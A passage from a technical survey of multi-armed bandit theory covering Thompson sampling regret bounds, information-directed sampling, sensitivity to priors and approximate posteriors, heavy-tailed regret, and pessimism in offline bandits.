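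Upper-bound rules have almost the same split, but as an inequality, because they choose the arm with the highest U. Their guarantee depends on the particular U that the learner uses, whereas Thompson sampling's holds for every U, and the learner never computes any of them. This matters when upper bounds are hard to compute. For example, each action might be a plan that must satisfy some linear constraints, and its reward a weighted sum with unknown weights. Thompson sampling draws a set of weights and solves an ordinary linear programme. Maximising a standard upper bound over the same plans is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

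For K arms with rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy take U to be the arm's average plus √((2 + 6 · ln T)/N), where N is its number of trials. This U is so rarely too low that the first term adds little. The allowance in the second term shrinks like 1/√N, so over n trials of one arm it adds up to a multiple of √n, and the total is largest when the arms share the trials equally. The result, for T above K, is

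BR(T) ≤ 2K + 4 · √(K · T · (2 + 6 · ln T)).

For ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 9,592, barely below the regret of 10,000 for a learner that gets no reward while the best arm always gives a reward of 1. The bound is useful for understanding how regret grows, but not for estimating its size.

Some results for upper-bound rules are harder to transfer. Atsidakou and colleagues proved a logarithmic bound on the Bayesian regret of Bayes-UCB, using the fact that the learner takes the arm with the highest index. They expect a similar analysis to work for Thompson sampling, but describe the extension as non-trivial.

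### A budget of information

A second argument gives a far smaller number. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, measure how much the learner finds out about which arm is best. If arm i is best with posterior probability pᵢ, the uncertainty about the best arm is the entropy

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ · ln pᵢ,

which is 0 when the learner is certain and ln K when all K arms are equally likely to be best. For arms A and B it is 0.50. A trial of B succeeds with probability 2/3, which raises B's chance of being best to 28.7% and the entropy to 0.60. A failure lowers them to 3.5% and 0.15. On average the entropy falls by 0.055, and this expected fall is the information gain. A trial of A has an information gain of only 0.0001, because one more result hardly changes what the learner believes about A.

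The information ratio of a round is

Γ = (expected loss)² / (expected information gain).

When Γ is small, the learner can lose a lot in a round only if it also expects to learn a lot. Suppose that Γ never exceeds some number G, and let gₜ be the expected information gain in round t. The expected loss in that round is then at most √(G · gₜ). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of T square roots is at most the square root of T times the sum of the terms under them, so

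BR(T) ≤ Σₜ √(G · gₜ) ≤ √(G · T · Σₜ gₜ) ≤ √(G · H · T),

where H is the entropy before the first trial. The last step holds because entropy can't fall below zero, so the gains can't add up to more than H. The proof for GP-UCB used a similar budget, but it counted information about the whole unknown function. Here only information about the identity of the best arm counts.

It remains to bound the ratio. Let mᵢ be arm i's posterior mean reward, and mᵢⱼ its expected reward if arm j is the best. Because J and J⋆ have the same distribution and are independent given the history,

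expected loss = Σᵢ pᵢ · (mᵢᵢ − mᵢ).

By Cauchy-Schwarz again, the square of this is at most K · Σᵢ pᵢ² · (mᵢᵢ − mᵢ)². Including the pairs in which i and j differ can only increase the sum, so the square is also at most

K · Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ · pⱼ · (mᵢⱼ − mᵢ)².

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then by Pinsker's inequality each squared difference is at most half the Kullback-Leibler divergence between arm i's reward distributions with and without the knowledge that j is best. Weighted by pᵢ · pⱼ, these divergences sum to Thompson sampling's information gain. The squared loss is therefore at most K/2 times the gain, so Γ ≤ K/2.

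With ten arms, each equally likely to be best, H is ln 10 = 2.303 and Γ is at most 5. Over 10,000 rounds,

BR(10,000) ≤ √(5 × 2.303 × 10,000) = 339,

or 0.034 per round. A more informative prior lowers the bound. If one arm is best with probability 0.9 and the other nine share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.545 and the bound is 165.

The ratio is also smaller when trying one arm gives information about the others. It is at most 1/2 if every trial reveals the reward each arm would have given, and at most d/2 if each arm's mean is a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights. For 1,000 arms with five features each, the regret bound for 10,000 rounds is at most 416, compared with 5,877 without the features.

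With a continuous range of arms, the entropy can be infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) avoids this by counting only information about a coarse approximation of the unknown parameters, which is enough for low regret when similar arms have similar rewards. More recently, *Thompson Sampling for Non-Monotone Convex Ridge Bandits* (2026) bounds the information ratio for problems in which the outcome is a convex function of a single weighted sum of the action's coordinates, with unknown weights.

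### Bounds without the entropy

Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, went back to the split with U and proved that

BR(T) ≤ 14 · √(K · T)

for every prior over rewards between 0 and 1. They take U to be the arm's average plus √(max{0, ln(T/(K · N))}/N), which contains the same logarithm that MOTS uses to cut off high draws. With this choice, the first term adds at most 6 · √(K · T) over the run and the second at most 7.6 · √(K · T). T appears only in the proof, so the learner doesn't need to know it, as it does for MOTS.

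Under some priors, every strategy has regret of at least √(K · T)/20. For ten arms and 10,000 rounds, this lower limit is 16, and Bubeck and Liu's upper bound is 4,427. The information bound is much lower, at 339, despite its extra factor of √(ln K). When all arms are equally likely to be best, Bubeck and Liu's bound is the smaller of the two upper bounds only beyond about 10^170 arms. Their bound settles how regret grows, but it gives a poor estimate of regret in any real problem.

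Some priors reduce regret far more than either bound indicates. Bubeck and Liu considered a learner who knows the means of two arms but not which arm has which mean, so every trial of either arm is informative about both. They proved that if Thompson sampling starts with one trial of each arm, and the noise is no more spread out than a normal distribution with variance 1, its regret is at most Δ + 578/Δ however long the run, where Δ is the gap between the means. The Lai-Robbins bound, which grows without limit, doesn't apply because it covers only strategies that must work for all possible means.

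### Arms worth trying although they cannot be best

*Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) turned the information ratio into a rule for choosing arms. In each round, information-directed sampling uses the choice probabilities that minimize the ratio. Its ratio is never higher than Thompson sampling's with the same posterior, so the bound √(K · H · T / 2) holds for it too. The table compares four rules for the next choice between arms A and B.

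| Rule | Chance of choosing B | Expected loss | Information gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, by posterior mean | 0% | 0.012 | 0.0001 | 1.68 |
| Information-directed sampling | 5.0% | 0.023 | 0.0028 | 0.19 |
| Thompson sampling | 20.3% | 0.058 | 0.0112 | 0.30 |
| Bayes-UCB | 100% | 0.238 | 0.0547 | 1.03 |

The greedy rule has low regret but gains almost no information, while Bayes-UCB gains the most information but has high regret. Information-directed sampling chooses B a quarter as often as Thompson sampling does.

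The difference can be much larger when arms are related. Thompson sampling never picks an arm that is certain to be suboptimal, even if picking it would reveal which of the others is best. In one of Russo and Van Roy's examples, one of K arms always gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. An extra arm gives 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning arm. Because this reward is never more than 1/2, neither Thompson sampling nor an upper-bound rule that uses the prior ever picks the extra arm. They try the ordinary arms one by one, and with K = 100 their regret averages 49.5 before they find the winner. Information-directed sampling picks the extra arm once, which identifies θ, so its total regret is less than 1.

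This example is contrived, but a shop that recommends products has a similar problem. Suppose a customer belongs to one of n types and strongly prefers products made for that type, and the shop shows m products at a time. If the shop knew the customer's type, it would show only products for that type. Thompson sampling therefore fills every display with products for a single type, and may take about n displays to find the right one. Information-directed sampling shows products for m different types at once, so it takes at most about n/m displays. With 100 types and five products per display, that is about 20 displays instead of 100.

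Information-directed sampling randomises, but it never needs to mix more than two arms. Russo and Van Roy show why a rule that depends only on the posterior needs some randomness. Suppose one arm has a known success rate of 1/2, and the other has a rate of either 3/4 or 1/4. If a deterministic rule picks the known arm once, the posterior doesn't change, so the rule picks that arm forever. If it never picks the known arm, it keeps picking the worse arm when the other arm's rate is 1/4. The exact Bayesian solution and Bayes-UCB need no randomness because their choices also depend on the round.

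Information-directed sampling also did well on ordinary bandits. Russo and Van Roy ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 rounds each, with ten success/failure arms and uniform priors. It had the lowest average regret, 18.0, and Thompson sampling and Bayes-UCB came closest to it. UCB1's average regret was 130.7, which is higher than the information bound's upper limit of 107 for Thompson sampling in this problem.

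These gains require more computation than Thompson sampling does. For success/failure arms, the learner computes the expected losses and information gains by numerical integration, and the computation grows with the square of the number of arms. For complicated models, the learner can estimate both quantities from posterior draws.

Looking only one trial ahead can also be a mistake. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) describes an arm whose first trial gives no information about which arm is best, but whose second trial reveals the answer. A learner that maximises immediate information gain never tries it. Neither does a learner that minimises the ratio, if that arm also has the highest expected loss. In this example one trial changes what the next can show, so it lies outside the standard bandit model.

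Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, adapt the rule to discounted rewards by changing the information measure and adding a tuning parameter. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) extends the rule by applying the K/2 argument separately to each situation in which the learner may have to choose.

### What Thompson sampling optimises

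*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* supplies an explicit objective for Thompson sampling with two arms. Let M be the expected value of the larger mean, and x the expected reward in the next round, which depends on how often the learner chooses each arm. Thompson sampling's choice probabilities give the x that minimises

(M − x)² + ν · x,

where ν is the covariance between μ₁ − μ₂ and its sign (+1 or −1). The first part is the squared expected loss, and it favours the arm that looks better. The second part rewards a lower x, and so favours exploring the other arm. The minimum is at x = M − ν/2. For arms A and B, ν is 0.116, which gives the expected loss of 0.058 in the table.

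Any two-armed rule fits this form if ν is twice the rule's expected loss, so the theorem's substance is its formula for ν. In that formula, ν is the variance of the sign, which measures uncertainty about which arm is better, multiplied by the average of two expected gaps, one given that the first arm is better and the other given that the second is. Thompson sampling therefore explores in proportion to how uncertain the best arm is and how much reward a mistake would lose.

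But uncertainty about the best arm isn't always a reason to try the arm that looks worse. Suppose one arm's mean has a normal posterior with mean 1 and variance 100, and the other's has mean −1 and variance 0.01. The first arm has the higher expected reward and is the only one with much left to learn about. Thompson sampling still picks the second arm 42% of the time.

The paper's benchmark is a policy that minimises the sum of squared expected losses over an endless run. If a policy's sum is S, its regret over T rounds is at most √(S · T), and the information-ratio argument shows that Thompson sampling's S is at most K · H / 2. The benchmark policy explores only when one arm offers more reward now and the other would reduce later losses more. In simulations with two success/failure arms and uniform priors, the benchmark's regret after 20 rounds was 30% lower than Thompson sampling's, and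 information-directed sampling did almost exactly as well as the benchmark.

In this small problem, the learner can close about 90% of the gap by making the best choice for the current round on the assumption that it will use Thompson sampling from then on. Rescaling ν doesn't work, because for any multiplier other than 1 there is a prior under which the learner commits to one arm for good although the other may be better. These comparisons cover only short runs, and the benchmark policy is an approximation when both arms are uncertain.

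### What the average leaves open

Bayesian regret can be low even if regret is high on some problems, and Russo and Van Roy use Markov's inequality to limit how common such problems can be. In the example with ten arms and 10,000 rounds, average regret is at most 339, so at most one problem in ten can have regret above 3,390, which is about a third of the maximum possible reward. For a kind of problem with a prior probability of 1%, the bound implies only that regret averages at most 33,900, which is more than the learner could lose in 10,000 rounds. A guarantee for one fixed set of means needs a frequentist proof like those in the previous section.

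The average applies to each problem when all problems are equally hard. In one such case, an arm's mean is a weighted sum of its features, the vector of unknown weights has a known length and a uniformly random direction, and the arms cover all directions equally. By symmetry, Thompson sampling's regret is the same for every direction. In most problems, though, some means are harder to learn than others. Russo and Van Roy point out that a learner who wants protection against the worst case should use a prior that puts more weight on the hardest problems instead of a uniform one.

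All these results also assume that the means are drawn from the learner's prior. Otherwise, the chosen arm and the best arm might not have the same distribution, and the first step of the argument fails.

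## From 2014: when the guarantees fail

Bounds on Bayesian regret assume that the arms' means are drawn from the learner's prior. Frequentist bounds drop that assumption, but each covers only particular priors and reward models. Both kinds usually require draws from the exact posterior. Both also describe average regret over many runs, which can hide a few runs with very high regret.

### When the prior is wrong

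For arms with one unknown parameter, Thompson sampling reaches the Lai-Robbins rate under several standard priors. With two unknown parameters, the choice of prior can be decisive, as Honda and Takemura (2013), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, showed. They studied Gaussian arms whose mean and variance σ² are both unknown, with priors whose density is proportional to

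(σ²)^(−1−k).

The prior is uniform over σ² when k = −1 and is the Jeffreys prior when k = ½. Thompson sampling reaches the best possible long-run rate whenever k is negative, but when k is positive, its regret can grow at least as fast as some positive power of T.

The problem arises when the better arm's first few rewards happen to be low and close together, because the learner then infers that the arm has a low mean and hardly any noise. Suppose the better arm has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the learner knows that the other arm's mean is −1, and the better arm's first two rewards are −2.00 and −2.01. Under the Jeffreys prior, a posterior draw of the better arm's mean exceeds −1 with a probability of about 1 in 160,000. Until one does, the learner keeps playing the other arm, so the posterior doesn't change and the learner loses 1 in expected reward per round.

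Such runs are rare, so their effect on the expected loss depends on whether the waits grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Let S be the sum of the squared deviations of the arm's first n rewards from their average. When S is small, the probability of a high enough draw is proportional to S^((n−1)/2 + k), and the average wait is the reciprocal of that probability. The density of S near zero is proportional to S^((n−3)/2). The product of the wait and the density is therefore proportional to S^(−1−k), whose integral near zero is finite only if k is negative. With the Jeffreys prior and two starting trials, the expected loss is of order √T when the waits are cut off at T rounds. A negative k prevents this by giving more weight to large variances, which makes the posterior less concentrated after a few similar rewards.

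An informative prior can fail more simply, by giving the truth too little probability. Liu and Li (2015) analyzed this problem for two arms and two candidate models in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*. In their hardest case, one arm succeeds half the time under both models. The other succeeds with probability ½ + Δ under the true model and ½ − Δ under the false one, so only trials of this second arm can distinguish the models. If the true model has prior probability p, Thompson sampling at first tries that arm in only a fraction p of rounds.

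With p = 0.01, Δ = 0.035 and 10,000 rounds, this initial rate would give about 100 trials, far too few to detect the difference, so the learner misses most of the 350 extra successes the better arm would give. In general, the worst-case regret is of order √(T/p). A prior that strongly favours the truth leads to much less regret. If p is 0.99 and the learner only has to avoid an arm that is worse by 0.035, it wastes about 100 trials and loses about 3.5 successes. The worst-case regret is then of order √((1−p)T). Liu and Li point out that EXP4, a non-Bayesian algorithm that can start from the same prior weights, has the same dependence on p up to logarithmic factors.

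Their proof relies on the fact that the reciprocal of the true model's posterior probability has the same expected value in every round. If the probability starts at 0.01, the expected reciprocal stays at 100, even though in most long runs both the probability and its reciprocal approach 1. The average stays that high because in a few runs the learner becomes almost certain of the wrong model, which makes the reciprocal very large.

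Many applications are too short for a learner to recover from a bad prior. A news site may have only ten chances to recommend an article before a visitor leaves. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compared Thompson sampling under the right and wrong priors over H rounds. They proved that the expected rewards differ by at most

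2 · H² · ε · B,

where B is the largest possible difference between two arms' means and ε is the total-variation distance between the priors, the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. In each round, the wrong prior changes the choice probabilities by at most 2ε on average, so the whole sequence of choices differs with probability at most 2Hε. A different sequence costs at most B in each of H rounds. For ten rounds, with ε = 0.01 and B = 1, the loss is at most 2. Simchowitz and colleagues also found priors that make the loss this large up to a constant factor, in problems with many more arms than rounds.

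The argument holds only if small changes in the posterior cause small changes in the choice probabilities. This is true of Thompson sampling's random draws but not of Bayes-UCB's posterior quantiles. If two arms' quantiles are almost tied, a tiny change in the prior can move Bayes-UCB's probability of choosing one of them from 0 to 1.

A learner that faces many similar short problems can estimate the prior from the earlier ones. For K success/failure arms with Beta priors, the method of Simchowitz and colleagues needs a number of problems proportional to K²/ε², up to a logarithmic factor, with at least two trials of the same arm in a problem. With only one trial per problem, the learner can estimate an arm's average success rate but not how much the rate varies between problems. They also simulated problems of ten rounds with six Gaussian arms, split into two groups with highly correlated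 means. After 5,000 problems of exploration, a learner that had estimated the means and correlations did about as well as one that knew the prior. A learner that estimated only the means levelled off well below that. Old records can also supply a prior, though biased records can mislead the learner.

### When the posterior is only approximate

For models such as neural networks, nobody can compute the exact posterior, so the learner draws from an approximation, such as the simpler distribution that variational inference fits to the posterior. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, proved that even a small error in the approximation can make regret grow in proportion to T if the error never shrinks.

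Suppose the exact posterior has become almost certain that arm 1 is best, while the approximation still gives arm 2 a 10% probability of being best. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the exact to the approximate distribution is then only ln(1/0.9) = 0.105, however much data there is. But the learner keeps choosing arm 2 in a tenth of rounds. If the means are 0.9 and 0.8, it loses 10,000 successes in a million rounds, whereas the Lai-Robbins formula gives a loss of about 31.

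The divergence in the other direction, from the approximate to the exact distribution, eventually becomes large enough to reveal this error. It is 1.06 when the exact probability that arm 2 is best is one in a million, and 4.3 when that probability is 10⁻²⁰. But even when this divergence is small, the approximation can fail in a different way, by giving some possibilities zero probability.

Suppose two arms are equally likely to be the better one, and trials of arm 2 give no information about the difference between them. An approximation that keeps only the models in which arm 2 is better has a divergence of ln 2 = 0.69 from the exact posterior. The learner then always takes arm 2 and never finds out whether arm 1 is better. The exact probabilities stay even, so the divergence never rises.

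Phan and colleagues illustrated both errors with two Gaussian arms whose mean rewards were 0.6 and 0.5. The prior wrongly favoured the second arm, with means of 0.1 and 0.9. In 1,000 runs of 100 rounds each, drawing from a posterior 4.5 times the correct width increased regret because the learner explored too much. Drawing from one 0.3 times the correct width also increased regret, because the learner mostly stayed with the worse arm.

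Forced trials fix the second kind of failure. If the learner picks a random arm with probability 1/t in round t, it tries every arm infinitely often, but the forced trials make up a vanishing share of the total. The exact posterior then concentrates on the best arm. If the divergence from the approximate to the exact posterior is bounded, even by a large number, the approximation concentrates on that arm too, and the average loss per round goes to zero. Forced trials can't fix the first kind of failure, in which the approximation keeps favoring a worse arm even after the exact posterior has concentrated on the best one.

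In *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems*, Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022) looked for conditions under which posterior quantiles work without forced trials. For success/failure arms, they require both Kullback-Leibler divergences to stay below a constant for every arm and round. The constant can be large because the exact posteriors of two arms with different means move further apart as data accumulate, so an error of fixed size cannot keep reversing their order.

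But the approximation still distorts extreme quantiles. If the approximate posterior puts probability p above some value, the exact probability there is at most a constant times p and may be as small as p · exp(−C/p) for a constant C. With Bayes-UCB's choice of p = 1/t, a worse arm's index could stay too high for a number of trials proportional to t. Huang and colleagues therefore use p = 1/√t, apart from a logarithmic factor, and prove that regret is of order √T up to logarithms. A larger p would reduce this excess exploration, but the best arm's index would be too low more often. In tests with success rates of 0.7 and 0.3 and deliberately distorted posteriors, the new rule had lower regret than Bayes-UCB and Thompson sampling, though each result averages only ten runs.

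The published version, *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (Huang, 2023), lowers the regret bound to order ln T. This result requires bounds on two different α-divergences, a family of measures that includes both Kullback-Leibler divergences as limits; a bound on one alone is not enough. If one divergence has α above 1 and the other has α below 0, bounding both keeps each tail probability under the approximation between two powers of the exact probability, up to constants. Taking logarithms turns these powers into constant factors, so a suitable quantile level can compensate for the error while increasing exploration only by a constant factor.

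Another approach is to control the sampler itself. Langevin sampling repeatedly nudges a parameter towards values that make the data more probable and adds random noise. After enough steps, the result is close to a posterior draw. Earlier bandit versions ran several steps after each reward and reused stored rewards. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective*, take one step per reward and average it into a running estimate, giving the nth step a weight that falls like 1/n. The learner adds Gaussian noise to each arm's estimate before choosing. If the reward model is smooth and its log-likelihood curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, worst-case regret is of order √(K · T · ln T).

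For Gaussian rewards with variance 1 and one unknown mean per arm, the proof of this guarantee requires added noise at least 16 times as wide as the exact posterior. The factor in front of ln T/Δ in the regret bound then exceeds 8,000, compared with 2 in the Lai-Robbins bound. Wang and colleagues used much less noise in some of their simulations, and their method often did better than standard ones. But regret grew almost linearly when they made the noise too small, began with too few trials of each arm, or based each step on too few recent rewards.

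### Many features and the widened posterior

Noise wider than the posterior is also central to the theory of linear bandits, where each action has a vector x of d features and its mean reward is x·θ, a weighted sum with unknown weights θ. Linear Thompson sampling draws a set of weights from the posterior and takes the best action under those weights. Its Bayesian regret is of order d · √T up to logarithms, which is the best possible rate. The standard frequentist bound, d^(3/2) · √T, is larger by a factor of √d and holds only for a modified rule whose draws have about √d times the posterior standard deviation.

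Widening the draws protects against an estimate that is too low for the best action. Let s(x) be the posterior standard deviation of action x's mean reward. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the confidence bounds in these proofs allow each estimate to be wrong by √d · s(x). With d = 25 features, the best action's estimate can be five standard deviations too low, and an ordinary draw makes up that shortfall with a probability of 3 in 10 million. Making the draws five times as wide raises the probability to 16%. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, state the general condition, called anti-concentration, that in every direction a draw must have at least some fixed chance of going far enough to cover the possible error.

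Widening also makes the draws less accurate. A draw contains errors in all d directions, so its total error is about √d times the error in any one direction, and the learner tends to pick an action that looks good because of that error. An optimistic rule adds √d · s(x) to each estimate without drawing at random, so its regret is only of order d · √T. Huang and colleagues proved that a linear version of Bayes-UCB has the same rate, because an action's quantile depends only on the uncertainty in that action's direction. They also showed that linear Thompson sampling keeps its d^(3/2) · √T rate under approximate inference, with larger constants, if two α-divergences stay bounded.

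In *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (2020), Nima Hamidi and Mohsen Bayati constructed problems in which the unwidened rule has linear regret for a number of rounds exponential in d. The widening is therefore more than a convenience for the proofs.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. The learner has independent standard normal priors on 100 weights, and every true weight is 1, only one standard deviation above the prior mean. Action A has all 100 features equal to 0.1, so its true mean reward is 10, but the learner's prior for that mean is standard normal. The learner knows that action B always pays 5. It takes A only if A's draw exceeds 5, which happens about once in 3.5 million rounds, and each time it takes B, it loses 5 relative to A. Multiplying the standard deviation of the draws by √100 = 10 raises the probability of taking A to 31%.

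If the prior were right, a sum this far above its expected value would be almost impossible, so such cases barely affect Bayesian regret. But if the weights average 1 instead of 0, A's reward will be about this high every time, because the modest errors in the prior for each weight add up to an enormous error in the prior for the sum.

Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, interpret the widening as a change to Bayes' rule. To form a tempered posterior, the learner raises the probability of each observed reward to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying by the prior. With a power of 1/d, each observation counts as 1/d of an observation. Once the data outweigh the prior, this multiplies the posterior variance by about d and the standard deviation by about √d, the same widening as in the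 earlier proofs. The interpretation extends those proofs beyond Gaussian models and gives regret of order d^(3/2) · √T · ln T. Roy, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors*, apply it to Gaussian processes. For a function of one variable and a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, their bound grows like T^0.67 up to logarithms, whereas the best possible worst-case rate is T^0.58.

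Jaiswal and colleagues also proved that tempering this strongly can cause the extra factor of √d in the regret. In their example, the learner chooses a value between −1 and 1 for each of d features, and every weight is either +μ or −μ, where μ is proportional to √(d/T). The best action matches every sign, and each wrong sign lowers the expected reward by 2μ. With 100 features, a million rounds and μ = 0.01, a perfect learner gets an expected reward of 1 per round. Tempering by 1/100 makes a million observations count as 10,000, so the posterior standard deviation of each weight is still at least about 0.01. On average, more than a tenth of the signs in each draw are therefore still wrong at the end of the run, which lowers the expected reward by at least 0.2 per round. In general, regret is at least of order d^(3/2) · √T, which matches the upper bound apart from the logarithm. Without tempering,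 this lower bound becomes negligible, so it doesn't show that the original rule also has the extra factor.

On less contrived problems, widening the draws often does more harm than good. For unrelated Gaussian arms, multiplying the standard deviation of the draws by √d makes the learner try each worse arm d times as often in the long run. Phan and colleagues' draws, which were 4.5 times too wide, increased regret even when the prior was misleading. In Chapelle and Li's advertising simulation, narrowing the draws helped slightly, but the learner's model of the clicks had the right form, so there was little room for the kind of error that widening protects against.

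Some methods are designed to explore more only where necessary. Hamidi and Bayati proposed adjusting the width to the data, which achieves the d · √T rate under additional conditions. Jaiswal and colleagues describe another method, Feel-Good Thompson sampling, which changes the likelihood to favour optimistic models and has a regret bound that matches the best possible rate.

### Rare runs with very large regret

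Even with a correct model and exact draws, the regret in a single run can be far from the average. In the earlier example with success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, the best arm's expected wait after a string of early failures is finite, because each extra failure makes the string ten times less likely but the wait only about five times longer. But the square of the wait grows about 25 times with each extra failure, so the variance of the wait is infinite if there is no limit on the number of rounds. A start with five failures has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and leads to an average loss of about 1,560 successes.

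Lin Fan and Peter Glynn proved in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (2021) that any rule that attains the Lai-Robbins rate has heavy tails like this. For Gaussian rewards, the probability that regret exceeds x falls only about as fast as 1/x, until x is close to the largest possible loss.

The reason is that an efficient rule must give up on an arm after very little evidence. Suppose rewards have variance 1 and an arm's average is y below its rival's known mean. A rule at the Lai-Robbins rate neglects the arm after about 2 · ln T / y² trials. If the arm is in fact better than its rival by Δ, the probability of so low an average after that many trials is about

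T^(−(1 + Δ/y)²).

When y is much larger than Δ, this is close to 1/T. A very large loss is therefore most likely to come from a few terrible early results. In such a run the learner can lose almost Δ · T, so even a probability of 1/T contributes to the average. Smaller losses are more common, and each tenfold range of regret contributes about equally, so the average grows like ln T. The standard deviation grows roughly like √T.

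Honda and Takemura found the same pattern with the priors that failed, where average regret was high because enormous losses occurred with fairly small probability. Chapelle and Li's narrowed posteriors carried a similar risk.

A company that runs many similar tests can expect its total loss to be close to the average. A hospital that runs one trial will probably do slightly better than average, but its trial could be one of the rare ones in which the better treatment starts badly and is then given to almost no patients. Fan and Glynn showed how an upper-confidence rule can reduce this risk by exploring more. Making the rule try an arm m times as many times before dropping it multiplies average regret by about m and lowers the probability of an extreme loss from about 1/T to about 1/T^m. When rewards are Gaussian with variance ¼, UCB1's loose allowance makes it explore about four times as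 much as an efficient rule, which raises its average regret but also makes extreme losses much rarer.

Over 10,000 rounds with a gap of 0.1 and a reward variance of 1, the Lai-Robbins formula gives an average regret of 184. Doubling exploration raises this to about 368 and lowers the chance of a regret of nearly 1,000 from roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million. The increase in average regret is worth accepting only if one large loss is much more harmful than many small ones.

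Exploring more is easier to justify if the reward model may be wrong. If the true variance is 2 and the learner assumes 1, misleading early results are far more common, and the chance of an extreme loss rises to roughly 1 in 100. Over longer runs, average regret then grows roughly like √T instead of ln T. Doubling exploration brings the chance of an extreme loss back to about 1 in 10,000.

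## 2020 and 2021: learning from fixed data and the turn to pessimism

A hospital that has finished a trial may want to choose a treatment from its records without running another trial. In this offline bandit problem, the learner has N records, each giving an arm and the reward that followed. A logging policy, such as doctors' habits or an earlier algorithm, chose the arms. Unlike in the pure-exploration problem described earlier, the learner can't decide how to divide the trials among the arms. It commits to one arm and gets no further results, so we measure its choice by simple regret, the gap between the mean rewards of the best arm and the chosen arm.

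Optimism works online because the learner can correct its mistakes using new results. When arm A has 90 successes in 100 trials and arm B has a single success, Bayes-UCB tries B but returns to A if B fails. Offline, a learner that picks B has to keep it, because no later failure can lower B's index. The problem is most extreme for an arm with no records. UCB1 begins by trying every such arm once, which offline would mean committing to an arm without knowing anything about it.

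### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If three options are all worth exactly zero, and each has an unbiased estimate with normal noise of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, it is 2.04. Differences between the options' true values reduce the effect but don't remove it. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the chosen option's estimate is still 0.54 too high on average. The 2006 paper gave this last figure as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader found an error in their simulation.

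An inflated estimate is not the same as a bad decision, as *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out. With three worthless options, the winning estimate is too high by 0.85, but the choice costs nothing because the other options are no better. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the two problems with an identity:

overestimate of the chosen arm = (highest estimate − best arm's true mean) + regret.

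They simulated website experiments that compare a few versions of a page or product. Various corrections made the winner's estimate more accurate, but to keep regret low they recommended simply picking the version with the highest average. When all arms have equally many records, any allowance that depends only on the number of records shifts every estimate by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. The winner's curse leads to worse decisions when some estimates are much noisier than others.

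The inflation can itself be a serious problem for people who rely on the estimates. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the placement of refugees in cities so that no policy could raise employment above that of random placement. A published method that predicts each refugee's chances with a model, and also uses predictions to evaluate the resulting policy, produced estimated gains of about 60%. Earlier studies of the real problem had reported gains of 22% to 75%. Of 55 recent papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*, 53 used this kind of evaluation.

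Using one half of the data to pick the policy and the other half to evaluate it removes the bias when the estimates are plain averages for a few arms. This can fail with predictive models, because models fitted to separate halves can share systematic errors. The gains for refugees may still be real. After seeing the criticism, one of the earlier research teams produced new estimates that don't depend on a model.

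### Arms that look good by chance

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, traced the harm to the decision itself. Let μ̂ᵢ be arm i's average in the records and let c be the arm that the learner picks. Its loss is

μ⋆ − μ_c = (μ̂_c − μ_c) + (μ⋆ − μ̂⋆) + (μ̂⋆ − μ̂_c),

where the star marks the best arm. If the learner picks the highest average, μ̂⋆ − μ̂_c can't be positive. The error in the best arm's average, μ⋆ − μ̂⋆, is zero on average, since the best arm is the same whatever the data show. But the overestimate of the chosen arm, μ̂_c − μ_c, is positive on average, because the learner chose that arm for its high average. Jin and colleagues call this part of the loss spurious correlation, because the choice and the error both depend on the same data.

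Uneven records can make it very large. Suppose the best arm has a mean of 1 and so many records that its average is practically exact. Ten other arms have a mean of 0 and one record each, with noise of standard deviation 1. Each of the ten has a 16% chance of showing a reward above 1, so the chance that at least one does is 82%, and the learner then loses 1. With a hundred records per arm, the same mistake would require an error of ten standard deviations.

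### The lower-confidence-bound rule

Penalising arms for having few records removes this part of the loss. Suppose that every arm's true mean lies within bᵢ of its average. The LCB rule picks the arm c with the highest lower confidence bound, μ̂ᵢ − bᵢ, and its guarantee takes three lines:

μ⋆ ≤ μ̂⋆ + b⋆ = (μ̂⋆ − b⋆) + 2b⋆

≤ (μ̂_c − b_c) + 2b⋆

≤ μ_c + 2b⋆.

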